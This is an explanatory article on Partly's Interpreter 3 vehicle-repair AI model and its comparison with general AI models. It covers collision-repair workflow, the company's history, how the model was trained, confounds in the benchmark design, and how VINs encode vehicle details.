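# Interpreter 3, Partly's AI model for vehicle repair, and its tests against general AI models

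## What Partly released, and the repair work it is meant for

Interpreter 3 is an AI model for vehicle repair. Partly, a company from New Zealand now headquartered in Austin, Texas, released it on November 17, 2026. It is a specialised model, which means it is trained for work in one field. General models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, handle many kinds of task, including repair.

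With the release, Partly (2026) published results for Interpreter 3 and six general models on three tasks. Interpreter 3 identified the exact variant (the model version, specified closely enough to determine which parts fit) of 19 in every 20 cars, compared with 4 in every 20 for the best general model, Claude Fable 5.2. It gave the exact manufacturer's part as its first answer for 75% of parts, compared with 63% for Gemini 4 Argon. Of the work it suggested adding to repair plans, 37% matched work the shop later added, compared with 17% for Gemini 4 Argon.

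The three tasks come from different points in a collision repair, the job of putting a car right after a crash.

### From arrival to invoice

When a damaged car comes into a body shop, an estimator lists the parts, labour and cost of the repair. The estimator must first identify the exact car. The make and model are not enough, because a manufacturer can build a single model in thousands of variants. The estimator starts with the vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code that identifies one car. Estimating software can use the VIN to bring up a build sheet, the manufacturer's record of how that car left the factory. CollisionWeek's *Crash Champions Renews CCC Agreement, Expands AI Estimating Rollout* (2026) describes one such product, which shows the installed options, trim packages, paint codes and parts information in the same program where the estimator builds the repair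 plan. A mistake in identifying the car is easy to miss, because the estimator can then look up every part correctly and still list parts for a different car.

Estimators then assess the damage. Some inspect the car from the outside, while others first take part of it apart, which is called teardown. Spamers (2026) explains in *Measuring the performance of Interpreter on real-world repair jobs* that teardown reveals hidden damage but adds time to the estimate. Remote estimators work only from photos and vehicle information.

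The estimator uses this to draw up a repair plan, which lists the parts and operations the job needs, and then prices it. The priced plan is the estimate, and an insurer often pays for the repair. Writing a first estimate typically takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to figures from CCC Intelligent Solutions, a supplier of estimating software, reported by CollisionWeek. CCC also has a photo-based tool that takes 70 seconds and captures, on average, 84% of the final repair bill, leaving the other 16% to be found later.

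The plan is hard to make quickly, and it should also follow the repair procedures of the original equipment manufacturer (OEM), meaning the carmaker. Shops have spent 30 to 45 minutes on some of this research, according to early results that OEC, a rival software company, reported for its own AI assistant in FenderBender's *OEC Unveils AI Across the Repair Lifecycle* (2026). Small items are easy to leave out. A new bumper may need particular clips and brackets, and manufacturers do not allow some parts to be reused, as Partly's white paper *Domain-Specific AI for the Collision Repair Industry* (2025) points out.

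Ordering the parts means more checking. Parts teams that compare each order with the manufacturers' catalogues by hand spend 30 to 45 minutes per estimate doing so, according to the white paper. Oscar Alanis, a former estimator in San Antonio who now works at Partly, recalls spending hours on part numbers and on calls to parts counters. When a wrong part gets through, the shop has to return it, finish the repair late and make a supplementary claim, according to SiliconANGLE's *Partly raises $50M at a $500M valuation* (2026). TechRadar's *Why automotive repair needs domain-specific AI, not general-purpose models*, an article by Partly's chief executive, Levi Fawcett, gives the example of a headlight that does not fit, which holds up the technician, delays the customer and costs the insurer considerably more. With the crushed-corner car, the technician would probably discover the mistake after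 taking the front end apart, and the car would sit there until the right headlight came.

Once the bumper is off, the technician may find a bent bracket that nobody could have seen from outside. The estimator then writes a supplement, which adds work or parts to the original estimate. Some supplements, like this one, are unavoidable. Others add something the original estimate left out, such as a clip or an operation that the manufacturer's procedure required from the start, and a better first plan would have avoided them. In both cases the shop may have to document the addition before it gets paid. Insurers also reduce individual lines of a repair bill and dispute labour rates, often enough that two former shop owners now sell a subscription service to help shops prepare their answers, as CollisionWeek's *Former Shop Owners Launch Collision CoPilot AI Research Tool for Insurer Disputes* (2026)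 reported.

Many cars have cameras and radar sensors for advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). After a repair, these may need to be reset, which is called ADAS calibration, before the car is ready to leave. I-CAR's *Repairability Technical Support Portal*, a reference site for the collision trade, gives camera aiming as one example of what keeps such systems running safely after a crash. If a calibration is missing from the repair plan, the shop can lose money by doing work it cannot bill for. Worse, if nobody does the work, the customer drives off with a sensor that may be pointing the wrong way.

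To close a job, the shop checks its suppliers' invoices, chases credits for returned parts and bills for its work. Partly (2026), which announced the company's assistant for body shops two weeks before Interpreter 3, says a shop's margin depends on details such as a line left off the estimate, a part for the wrong trim, a supplement without evidence or a car waiting on parts. The amount of money at stake is harder to estimate. Alanis reckons that an estimator freed from looking up parts could handle two or three more repair orders a week, each worth $5,000 to $10,000. That would add $10,000 to $30,000 of work a week, before costs, but only in a shop where the estimator's time is the bottleneck. A shop short of technicians or floor space would gain less.

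### The company

Partly grew out of AllGoods, a New Zealand online marketplace founded by two childhood friends, Levi Fawcett and Nathan Taylor. Fawcett had been an engineer at Rocket Lab. According to *Investment Notes* by Square Peg, an investor, they noticed that car parts, unlike everything else on AllGoods, were in heavy demand, mostly from outside New Zealand. In 2020 they switched entirely to parts. *Investment Notes* (2020) by Blackbird, another investor, describes the first products as PartsPal, an inventory program for parts sellers, and an accompanying marketplace. Partly already faced the problem that Interpreter is meant to solve, which is that a part number is of little use to a buyer who does not know which vehicles the part fits.

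Sources differ on how many founders Partly has. Icehouse Ventures, a third investor, lists five on its page *Partly*: Evan Jia, Levi Fawcett, Mark Song, Tony Austin and Nathan Taylor. The NZ Herald credited Fawcett with founding the company and explained that Austin's claim to be a founder rests on his investment in an early round in 2020. Austin, who had run eBay Motors in the United Kingdom and held senior posts at Amazon, later joined the staff as chief strategy officer. Blackbird wrote in October 2020 that early AllGoods employees were moving to Partly as co-founders, which probably explains the other three names.

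Sources also label the early funding rounds differently. Blackbird led what it called a seed round in October 2020, while the Herald reports a "pre-seed" round of NZ$1.7 million that year. Partly raised another NZ$3.7 million in October 2021. The Herald calls this the seed round and gives a valuation of NZ$50 million, while Startup Daily's *Partly* calls it a pre-series A. Peter Beck, the head of Rocket Lab and Fawcett's former boss, was among the backers. In December 2022 Partly raised NZ$37 million (US$21 million) at a valuation of NZ$180 million. Octopus Ventures led that round, which was then the largest Series A in New Zealand's history.

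In early June 2026, NBR's *Kiwi startup Partly almost a unicorn after Series B raise* (2026) reported that the next round had raised NZ$90 million at a valuation of NZ$900 million. The lead investor had not yet been disclosed, but later that month Partly (2026) named it as DST Global Partners. The round was US$50 million at a valuation of US$500 million. In New Zealand dollars, the valuation had risen fivefold in three and a half years. DST was also an early backer of Anthropic, whose models are among those in Partly's November comparison.

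Alongside the funding, Partly moved its headquarters and core executives from New Zealand to Austin to be near the US collision repair market, which it estimates at more than $100 billion and about 250,000 repairers. Fawcett said the company preferred Texas for its closeness to "real world businesses" (The Real Deal, *Austin lands another AI tenant as Partly moves HQ from New Zealand*, 2026). He told GoAuto that New Zealand remains the engineering base. By November 2026 Partly had more than 220 employees, with other offices in San Francisco, London, Christchurch and Auckland.

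### From parts catalogue to Interpreter 3

Interpreter is named after the parts interpreter, a person who works out which parts a job needs. In *Team Spotlight*, Matt Goodson, Partly's director of engineering, said that about 17 million people do this work and that the average search takes 23 minutes (Goodson, 2024). He presented Partly Interpreter as a tool that does the search instantly. To build it, Partly had to create a universal parts catalogue with one standard, because each manufacturer arranges and names its parts differently.

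Repairers used that tool by filling in fields. According to Partly's *Accurate, intelligent parts interpreter*, they entered a job number and a licence plate, chose the area and severity of the collision, and then picked from groups of related parts. The software included only the parts that belonged to the job, and the repairer could search for more. Much of the machine learning was used earlier, to sort the manufacturers' raw data into Partly's standard.

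By October 2025 Partly was calling Interpreter a "foundational model for parts". A foundation model, as the term is more often written, is a large AI model that serves as the base for many different products. Partly's white paper from that month describes a system that takes in text, diagrams and images. It could check a finished parts list against the VIN, flag wrong numbers and missing components, or work out the required parts from a record of the damage. The system still relied on the catalogue, but users no longer had to start from it.

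By the middle of 2026, Partly had widened its claim again, from parts to repair as a whole. Partly's *The world's first AI model that understands repair* includes a model card (a short technical description) that presents Interpreter as a language model for the repair industry that accepts text, photos, video and voice. The card also reports a test on real repair jobs, in which an estimator using Interpreter reached 98.8% accuracy on parts lists, compared with 92.1% using current tools. That test measured a person and the model working together, so its result does not apply to the November tests, where the model gave the answers.

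Partly says version 3 adds reasoning. The model works through a repair problem in steps, using specialised models and other tools, and asks for clarification when a request does not make sense. The estimator still makes the final decision. It is hard to tell how large an advance this is, because Partly had already described, in the model card, a model that could plan a job, work through it and show the reasoning behind each part it recommended. The earlier descriptions also have no version numbers, so it is unclear which, if any, corresponds to an Interpreter 2.

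### PartlyRepair AI and where shops use Interpreter

Most estimators who use Interpreter will do so through PartlyRepair AI, an assistant for body shops that runs on the model. Partly launched it on November 3, 2026 at the SEMA Show, a trade fair in Las Vegas. Partly calls the assistant "agentic", meaning that it carries out a series of steps by itself as well as answering questions. It started with six agents, each for a particular kind of work. The launch announcement does not name them but describes three areas they cover.

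The assistant checks the estimate against OEM procedures and flags parts and operations that are wrong or may be missing. For procurement, it compares several suppliers on price, speed and quality, then prepares the order and handles the administration of placing it. At the end of the job, it reconciles invoices and follows up on credits. Shops can use it without connecting it to their other software, and the price depends on how many repair orders they complete each month. It is on sale to US shops of any size, and some of the country's largest multi-site operators are piloting it.

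Interpreter has been in daily use for longer outside the United States. Partly's *Collision Parts Procurement for repairers* describes an ordering app called Repair, available in New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which identifies parts from a damage assessment and compares suppliers' current prices. In January 2026 Partly (2026) announced a link between this app and Panel Quote, a program New Zealand shops use to manage their jobs, so that parts lists, prices and delivery updates pass between the two without being retyped. According to Icehouse Ventures, Partly has more than 1,000 business customers in five countries.

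Partly says that repairers on its platform in New Zealand and the United Kingdom order parts nine times faster and have 2.4 times fewer returns. Both figures already appeared in the October 2025 white paper, which drew on more than 100,000 jobs and gave the 2.4 figure for wrong parts ordered, not returns. They therefore describe an earlier version of Interpreter, used inside an ordering system where people checked the results.

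## What was compared: Interpreter with its catalogue, general models with the web

In the November 2026 tests, Interpreter 3 had no estimator to correct its answers. It could consult Partly's licensed catalogue, which contains vehicle and parts data that carmakers supply under contract and that is not on the open web. The six general models could search the web. This difference makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can score well by being better at repair or by having access to better data. Interpreter may have had both advantages, and the way Partly built it makes them hard to separate.

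### How Partly built Interpreter

Partly began by collecting data. Its white paper lists licensed data from manufacturers, government records, manual research by car specialists and teardowns of dismantled vehicles. Partly's older description of the product also mentions records of changes made on production lines and at ports. The manufacturers' data is accurate but often lacks details that a repairer needs. Partly's *Foundation Model for Parts* gives the examples of fitting hardware, changes for particular markets, paint finishes and supersessions, where one or more new part numbers replace a retired one.

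Partly (2026) says that Interpreter draws on build sheets and other licensed data to answer questions about more than 1 million vehicle configurations. The data comes from more than 50 manufacturer brands, and Interpreter's repair knowledge goes back more than 30 years. The collection still has gaps. On its *Foundation Model for Parts* page, which predates Interpreter 3, Partly put its coverage at 91% of vehicles across the top 58 manufacturers.

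Partly then made the data consistent, using a single standard it had written for all makes. One difficulty, Goodson explained, was that some information about whether a part fits exists only in diagrams or free-text notes. The standard covers 35,000 part types, along with assemblies and supersessions, according to Partly's *Unified, common language for all vehicles and parts*. An assembly is a group of parts that belong together on the car. Manufacturers tend to group parts according to their computer-aided design files, which suit the people who build the car. Partly's *Foundational AI model for parts* describes Human-Centric Assembly, which instead groups parts the way people think about a car, so a repairer working on a damaged front end can find the bumper, bonnet, sensors and fixings together.

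Experienced parts interpreters manually fit some of the manufacturers' parts into this standard, using software that Partly wrote for the purpose. They record each part's type, assembly and position on the car. Manufacturers' catalogues typically lack these details, according to Partly's *Parts Classifier*. Machine learning then applies the same scheme to far more parts than people could label. Another Partly program helps staff resolve ambiguous vehicle identifiers and catalogue entries.

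Partly checks its labels by measuring how often its experts agree. Two people label the same part independently, and a program called InterAnnotator helps the team find where their answers differ. Frequent disagreement suggests that the naming rule is unclear or the part is hard to recognise, and a model trained on such labels would reproduce the inconsistencies. Two experts can also make the same mistake. Returned orders provide a second check, because buyers send back parts that don't fit even when the experts agreed on the label. Partly's quality team uses those returns to refine its models.

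Partly trained Interpreter on text, diagrams and photos together. A bumper bracket may appear as a line in a parts list, a numbered shape in a diagram and a piece of bent metal in a photo, and the model must connect all three to the same part number. In its funding announcement, Partly (2026) said it also used human feedback, synthetic data (artificial examples) and a continuing supply of live data in the training.

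The mid-2026 model card also describes reinforcement learning on past repair jobs. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Past repairs suit this method because the finished record can serve as an answer key. For example, a program could compare the model's draft parts list with the parts the shop ended up using. Partly has not explained how it calculates the score. If the score rewards only agreement with the record, the model will also learn to repeat the shops' mistakes.

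Version 3 added step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools on top of this.

Partly has not published Interpreter's size, its detailed training recipe or the base model that training started from. Developers of specialised models often start from a general model that somebody else has trained. If Partly did this, the tests measure in part what the catalogue and extra training in repair added to a general model. If Partly trained Interpreter from scratch, a far narrower model has beaten six of the strongest general ones, which would be more surprising.

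### Weights, database and tools

An AI system can get facts about cars from its weights or from a database, and it can use tools to find or check them.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, which it can use without looking anything up. Weights are good for general patterns, such as which parts usually break when a car hits a post. They are less reliable for long part numbers, especially rare ones, and they do not change when a manufacturer updates its catalogue.

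A database stores facts outside the model. If the database is accurate and the model looks up the right entry, the answer is exact. The database's owner can also correct an entry without retraining the model. Tools are programs that the model can run, such as a web search, a calculator or a second model that recognises parts in photos.

Suppose a carmaker replaced the part number of a headlight last week. A model may know from its weights that the same car came with two kinds of headlight, and that it needs to find out which kind this one has. It can use a lookup tool to find the build sheet by VIN, which shows the kind fitted. The current part number has to come from the database, since the model finished training before the number existed. If the answer is right, the weights, the lookup tool and the database all contributed, and the score alone does not show how much each one did.

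Interpreter 3 has weights, a database and tools. Partly's technical documentation, *Parts Interpretation API*, gives some idea of how the database works. When another program submits a VIN or licence plate, Partly's system fetches the car's data, translates it and stores it ready for use. One request can cover up to 100 vehicles. As for the tools, Partly's job advertisement *ML Research Engineer Intern/Graduate, NZ* (2026) describes work that mixes modelling with ranking, classification, retrieval and hand-written rules. It does not describe Interpreter 3 specifically, but it suggests that Partly's engineers do not expect one large model to do everything.

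The general models also had weights and at least one tool, web search, with the open web in place of the database. Partly had argued in its white paper that public information on which parts fit which cars is fragmented and often unreliable, and that accurate data requires an expensive licence. If that is right, the general models started the tests with a serious handicap unrelated to their ability to reason about repair.

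### The cases and the six general models

Partly ran the comparison itself in November 2026. Partly says the tests covered 250 vehicles, 257 parts and 100 repair jobs from a US shop whose data it had not used to train Interpreter. Interpreter learns from past jobs and live data, so training on that shop's data might have exposed it to the test repairs and their outcomes. The licensed catalogue still includes the cars and parts, as it should, because Interpreter is designed to look parts up in it.

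A single shop is a narrow sample, because it sees the makes people drive in its area and has its own habits in writing estimates. A shop that repairs mostly older imports might get different results from all seven models. The number of cases is less of a problem. With 257 parts, chance could move a score of 63% by about six percentage points in either direction, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 250 cars, it could move a score of 20% by about five points. Interpreter's lead in identifying cars was many times larger than that, so chance cannot explain it.

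The general models came from three companies:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-6 Astra
- **Google:** Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2

Of Google's three models, Carbon and Argon are designed for complex reasoning and long tasks, and Hydrogen for speed (Kumari, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*). Including Hydrogen therefore made the speed comparison more demanding for Interpreter. Carbon and Hydrogen came out only the week before Partly published its results.

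The general models were strong competitors. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* reports scores for four of them on Agents' Last Exam, a test of 122 professional tasks. Carbon completed 45.9% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 43.4%, GPT-6 Astra 42.6% and Argon 40.2%. Carbon completed only seven more tasks than Argon, and its lead did not carry over to Partly's test of parts, where Argon came first among the general models. Partly's announcement gives part and repair-plan scores only for Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so how far Carbon trailed Argon is unknown.

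OpenAI also released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but it is unclear whether Partly could have used it in time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. On OpenAI's own test of long professional projects, the gain was 6.2 points. An improvement of that size in repair would narrow but not close the gap on parts, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62% and Interpreter 75%. The new model would still need a source for the data missing from the web.

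Partly's announcement gives little detail about how it ran the general models. It leaves out the prompts, the amount of reasoning each model could do, any limit on searches and the full scoring rules. These choices can affect the results. For example, a model told to name a variant in every case would make more wrong guesses than one allowed to say it was unsure. *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a set of general model tests from Stanford's research centre CRFM, lets anyone read the raw prompts and see where most of the templates came from. Partly explained more of its own method in June, when Spamers described which repairs an earlier test left out and why.

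### A better product or a better model

A shop owner may want to know whether Interpreter 3 is more useful than a general AI assistant. The November tests are much better evidence on that question than on one a researcher may ask, which is whether training a model on repair makes it better at repair.

An estimator who subscribes to a general assistant gets roughly what Partly tested, a capable model with web search, while a subscriber to Partly's product gets Interpreter and the catalogue together. It matters little to the estimator whether the right headlight number came from the model's weights or from a licensed database. Letting Interpreter use its catalogue was therefore reasonable for comparing what estimators would actually use, and removing it would have made the test less realistic.

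Even so, the shop has other choices that Partly did not test, such as OEC's AI Repair Assistant. FenderBender reported that this tool answers questions directly from manufacturers' repair procedures, and that a separate non-AI check confirms each procedure before the user sees it. The scores of Gemini and Claude don't help an owner choose between Partly and OEC.

Interpreter had both repair training and the licensed catalogue, and the general models had neither, so researchers can't separate the effects of the two. That would take four sets of results, from models with and without repair training, each tested with and without the catalogue. Partly has reported two of them.

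| | With the licensed catalogue | Without the licensed catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpreter 3** | Reported | Not reported |
| **General models** | Not reported | Reported, with web search |

The missing results would help explain Interpreter's lead in the parts test, where it scored 75%, 12 points above Gemini 4 Argon's 63%. If Argon scored 75% with Partly's catalogue, access to data would be enough to explain the lead, and a software company could match Interpreter's score by connecting a general model to a good parts database. If Argon stayed at 63%, the catalogue alone would be of little use to it, and the explanation would have to involve Interpreter's training or tools. A score of 71% would mean that the catalogue could make up eight of the 12 points. If Argon scored above 75%, it would be the better model when both had the same data.

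Testing Interpreter without the catalogue would show how much it knows about parts from training. If it still scored close to 75%, most of the knowledge would be in its weights. A fall to 63% or below would show that Interpreter depends on the catalogue, as a good human parts interpreter does. The training could still be valuable, because it may have taught the model to use the catalogue well.

For this reason, neither missing test is enough by itself. If Interpreter fell to 60% without the catalogue and Argon reached only 65% with it, the training alone would appear to add nothing and the data alone very little, so the advantage would come from having both.

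A test could also give the general models either Partly's catalogue or the manufacturers' original data. Partly's experts spent years renaming, grouping and correcting that data to build the catalogue. Testing a general model with Partly's catalogue would show how much Interpreter's training and tools add. With the original data, the general model would have to handle the inconsistencies that Partly has removed. If it did well with Partly's version and badly with the originals, the catalogue would be the most valuable thing Partly has built, ahead of the AI model.

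These tests look practical. BMW sells qualified companies access to the same repair instructions, wiring diagrams, labour times and spare-parts data that its own workshop applications use, in a form that software can read. Infomedia's *Parts API* describes a similar service, which matches parts to a VIN and returns supersessions, quantities and applicable dates. A developer could connect a general model to either. Partly already has the necessary data and software, although its contracts with manufacturers may restrict what it can send to another company's model.

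Until somebody runs these tests, the existing scores offer some hints. The catalogue probably explains much of the gap in identifying cars, because the general models did very badly there and the open web mostly lacks records like build sheets. It probably matters less for parts, since three general models found at least half of the part numbers without it. An effect of training is most likely to show up in the repair-plan test. A list of the parts that fit a car can't be used to predict which work a particular shop will add later, but a model could plausibly learn this from past repair jobs. Licensed repair procedures could still account for some of Interpreter's lead there, if it could consult them.

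### How much the set-up can change a score

The software around a model, which testers call a harness, can also affect how well the model performs. It passes the task to the model, controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next, and runs any tools the model calls.

The effect can be very large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in Partly's comparison, on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other harness, which used OpenAI's own features, the model kept its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. Its best score there was 99.9%, and that run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the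 best standard run.

The amount of reasoning testers allowed also mattered, but mainly in the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the highest. With OpenAI's features, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize found that the runs with OpenAI's features were also about 3.7 times faster overall. Speed therefore depends on the set-up too, including in Partly's test, where Gemini 4 Argon typically took 67 seconds to find a part and Interpreter took 36.

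A different harness would not necessarily raise the general models' repair scores by 37 points. The games last for many turns, so a model that loses track of its earlier reasoning is at a great disadvantage, whereas finding a part takes about a minute and needs much less memory. The settings that matter more in the parts test are probably how many searches the model can make and whether it can open a parts diagram or only read a short extract from a page.

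Sometimes the harness makes almost no difference. Snorkel AI ran another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, on Agents' Last Exam with two harnesses, and the model completed 29.5% of the tasks with each. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, it got 58.9% and 57.9%. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task, so the only way to find out how much the harness matters in repair is to try several set-ups.

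Different organisations can also get different results when they test the same model on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discusses this for a set of difficult mathematics problems on which both OpenAI and Epoch AI, a research group, had tested OpenAI's models. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or allowed the models more computing time. OpenAI knew its own models well enough to set them up to do their best. Partly has the same advantage with Interpreter, while the general models' scores depend on how much effort went into setting them up for repair. If Partly published the prompts and settings, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could check whether a different setup would improve their models' scores.

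ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a set-up where the model could write and run its own programs. It advised readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Interpreter 3's scores are best read the same way, with the catalogue counted among its tools.

### Repair work outside the tests

Partly's home page lists eight areas of repair knowledge: damage, parts, procedure, labour, supply, fault, inspection and assembly. The November tests involved identifying the car, finding parts and spotting work missing from a repair plan. They therefore covered parts well and touched on procedure and labour, but left out much of the rest.

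Damage assessment is the largest omission for a collision shop, because the estimator has to decide what is broken before looking up any parts. Partly had tested this separately in June, with an earlier version of Interpreter, in a test called Interpreter's Last Exam. The model received photos, vehicle information and a description of the damage, and had to write the parts list without help. Spamers scored the lists with F1, a measure that falls when a list leaves out necessary parts or includes unnecessary ones. This mattered because human estimators working from photos tended to list more parts, while some models were more cautious. The test included only small and medium damage. In a heavy collision more of the damage is hidden, and Partly's records did not show whether the estimator had taken the car apart before writing the list.

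Diagnosing faults is a different problem from matching part numbers to cars, and skill at matching is poor evidence of skill at diagnosis. The mechanic knows which car is in the workshop but not what is wrong with it, so even a perfect parts catalogue is of limited help. S&P Global's *How artificial intelligence is reshaping vehicle repair and diagnostics* (2026) describes separate AI tools that companies are building for this work. Bosch has demonstrated an assistant called Super Technician, which searches the company's records of known problems and solutions. Meko, a Swedish parts distributor, offers a service that uses a decade of repairs from its own workshops. Uptake looked at a fleet whose vehicles each produced nearly 8,000 fault codes a year, and it says AI can reduce these to between five and ten problems worth acting on.

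The tests also did not cover choosing a supplier, which PartlyRepair AI does for shops. The best order depends on price, delivery time, the insurer's rules and whether a recycled part is acceptable, so there may be no single right answer to score against.

Partly also did not report a test that followed one damaged car from the first photo to the finished order. In a shop, the tasks depend on each other. If the model picks the wrong variant, it may then choose a headlight that fits that variant but not the car being repaired. Separate scores for identifying cars and finding parts do not show how often that would happen.

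## The exact vehicle: what a VIN tells and what it leaves open

Choosing the right headlight depends on knowing the exact variant of the car. In Partly's test, the best general model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the variant for only 4 cars in 20 when given a VIN and web access, while Interpreter 3 identified it for 19 in 20. Much of the gap probably arises because a VIN, though unique to one car, describes it only roughly.

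### What makes a variant exact

Buyers usually describe a car by its make, model, model year and trim, for example a 2025 Subaru Legacy Premium. Subaru is the make, or brand, and Premium is the trim, a level of equipment. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines the other two terms loosely. A model is a name that a manufacturer gives to a family of similar vehicles. A model year doesn't have to match the calendar year when the factory built the car, and production for one model year can last up to 24 months.

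An exact variant is narrower than any of these, because it has to determine which parts fit. How narrow it must be depends on the part. A moonroof doesn't affect which front bumper fits, but it requires a roof panel with an opening. Two cars of the same trim can therefore be the same variant for a bumper but different variants for a roof panel, if only one has a moonroof.

A carmaker can reach thousands of variants with a short list of options. Ten options that buyers can take or leave independently give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a choice of two engines doubles that to 2,048. Carmakers often sell options in packages, which reduces the number, but other differences increase it. A car for Britain has its steering wheel on the right and may need different headlights. Parts can also vary by factory. Tesla's *Vehicle Identification Number (VIN)*, its key to the codes, lists lithium iron phosphate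 batteries for the Model Y only on cars built in Shanghai. A carmaker may also redesign a bracket halfway through the model year, so that cars built in March and April look identical but take different parts. Across all makes, Goodson put the number of unique configurations on the road at hundreds of millions.

### Decoding one VIN

Carmakers that sell in the United States must explain their VIN codes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. Frooshani (2024), a regulatory manager at Subaru, submitted the company's codes for 2025 models, along with a sample VIN for a Legacy, 4S3BWAB6XS3002001.

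| Position | Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4S3 | Passenger car made by Subaru and assembled in Indiana |
| 4–5 | BW | Legacy sedan |
| 6 | A | 2.5-litre, four-cylinder petrol engine with 182 horsepower |
| 7 | B | Base trim with the alloy wheel pack |
| 8 | 6 | The set of seat belts and airbags |
| 9 | X | Check digit |
| 10 | S | Model year 2025 |
| 11 | 3 | Plant in Lafayette, Indiana; all-wheel drive with a continuously variable transmission |
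| 12–17 | 002001 | Sequential number |

The current US rules are in Part 565 of Title 49 of the federal regulations. eCFR's *§ 565.15 Content requirements*, the government's online text of the main rule, requires positions 4 to 8 of a passenger car's VIN to identify the make, line, series, body type, engine type and restraints. Each manufacturer chooses its own codes for these. Subaru includes more than the rule requires. For example, an F in position 7 would mean the Legacy was a Premium with keyless entry, a moonroof and navigation.

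The check digit helps catch copying errors. To calculate it, software converts each letter to a set number, multiplies each number by a weight for its position, and adds the results. For this VIN, the total is 219. Dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, which is written as X. Almost any single wrong character would change the remainder, so the software can reject a mistyped VIN before anyone orders parts with it.

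The year codes in position 10 repeat every 30 years, so an S could mean 1995 or 2025. On cars and light trucks, a letter in position 7 means the model year is 2010 or later, and a digit means it is earlier. The B in Subaru's example therefore settles the year as well as the trim.

The manufacturer assigns the last six characters in sequence during production, so they don't describe the car's equipment. But a parts department can use them with the rest of the VIN to find that car's build sheet.

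A vehicle's build sheet supplies much of what its VIN leaves out. *10 vehicle details not decoded by the VIN pattern* (2012), by the vehicle data supplier DataOne Software, lists paint, upholstery and optional equipment among the details a VIN omits. Whether a VIN encodes trim and transmission depends on the manufacturer. Subaru encodes both, but DataOne found that VINs rarely encode the transmission directly and do not identify trim consistently. DataOne's *The Challenges of VIN Decoding Light-Duty Trucks* gives the example of the 2019 Chevrolet Colorado, whose 2.5-litre engine came with either a manual or an automatic transmission.

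Anyone can decode a VIN for free with NHTSA's tool. NHTSA's *About vPIC* says the data comes from manufacturers' filings. For most major brands, NHTSA is about 99% confident that it can decode vehicles from model year 1995 onwards. The general models may have been able to use this tool if their web access let them submit a VIN.

It would not have given them a build sheet, though. Frenchik explains in *Vehicle Identification Number (VIN), Using Manufacturer VIN Specifications as a Standard* that the agency's database leaves out sequential numbers because a complete VIN counts as personal information. NHTSA defines a "vehicle configuration" as a group of similar vehicles whose VINs share the first 11 characters, or the first 14 for small manufacturers. *Spec*, the documentation for the car-shopping site Edmunds' decoder, describes the same approach. Edmunds shortens each VIN to its first 11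 characters, minus the check digit, and relies on the manufacturer to look up the individual car.

NHTSA warns that a blank field in its results means only that the agency has no data, and that the feature may still be available on the vehicle. A model that treated a blank as "not fitted" could rule out the correct bumper.

### European VINs

The 17-character VIN follows an international standard, ISO 3779 (ISO, 2009), which sets out its content and structure. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2024. Europe and the United States fill in the format differently.

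European Union rules (EUR-Lex, 2025) only require positions 4 to 8 to indicate the "general characteristics" of the vehicle. If a manufacturer doesn't need all five characters, it can fill the rest as it likes. Porsche puts the letter Z in positions 4 to 6 of its European cars, where its American cars have codes for details such as the airbags. The EU rules also don't reserve a position for the model year or the factory.

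The same VIN character can mean different things depending on where a car was built. On Teslas built in the United States, position 10 gives the model year. On those built in Berlin or Shanghai, it gives the calendar year of manufacture, according to Tesla. An American-built Model Y with an S in that position could date from late 2024, while a German-built one dates from 2025.

The EU made the check digit compulsory for new types of vehicle in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2026, so software cannot rely on it to catch a typing mistake in an older European VIN. Repairers depend on the manufacturer's records for details that the VIN omits. EU law requires manufacturers to keep each vehicle traceable by its VIN for 30 years.

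Partly's test cases came from a US shop, so the general models probably worked mostly with the more informative kind of VIN. They might well have scored lower on European cars.

### Two cars with the same code

Some American VINs also leave many details unspecified. Toyota's *26MY VIN Coding System* has only three codes for positions 4 to 8 of the 2026 RAV4's VIN, one each for the hybrid with four-wheel drive, the hybrid with two-wheel drive and the plug-in hybrid with four-wheel drive. The codes also cover the body, restraints and weight class, but not trim, headlights or parking sensors.

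Suppose two four-wheel-drive hybrids leave Toyota's plant in Woodstock, Ontario, one after the other, and only the first has parking sensors in its front bumper. Their VINs, invented here to follow Toyota's system, are 2T36CRAV0TW000001 and 2T36CRAV2TW000002. They differ only in the sequential number and in the check digit, which changes because the sequential number does. But the first car needs a bumper cover with holes for the sensors, and the second needs a plain one.

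Even a perfect decoder gives the same description of both cars, and better reasoning does not help, because neither VIN contains the information needed to answer the question. The two build sheets would make the problem easy. An estimator with the cars could also look at the bumpers, though a radar unit behind the cover or the exact headlight type may be harder to see. In Partly's test, the general models started from a VIN.

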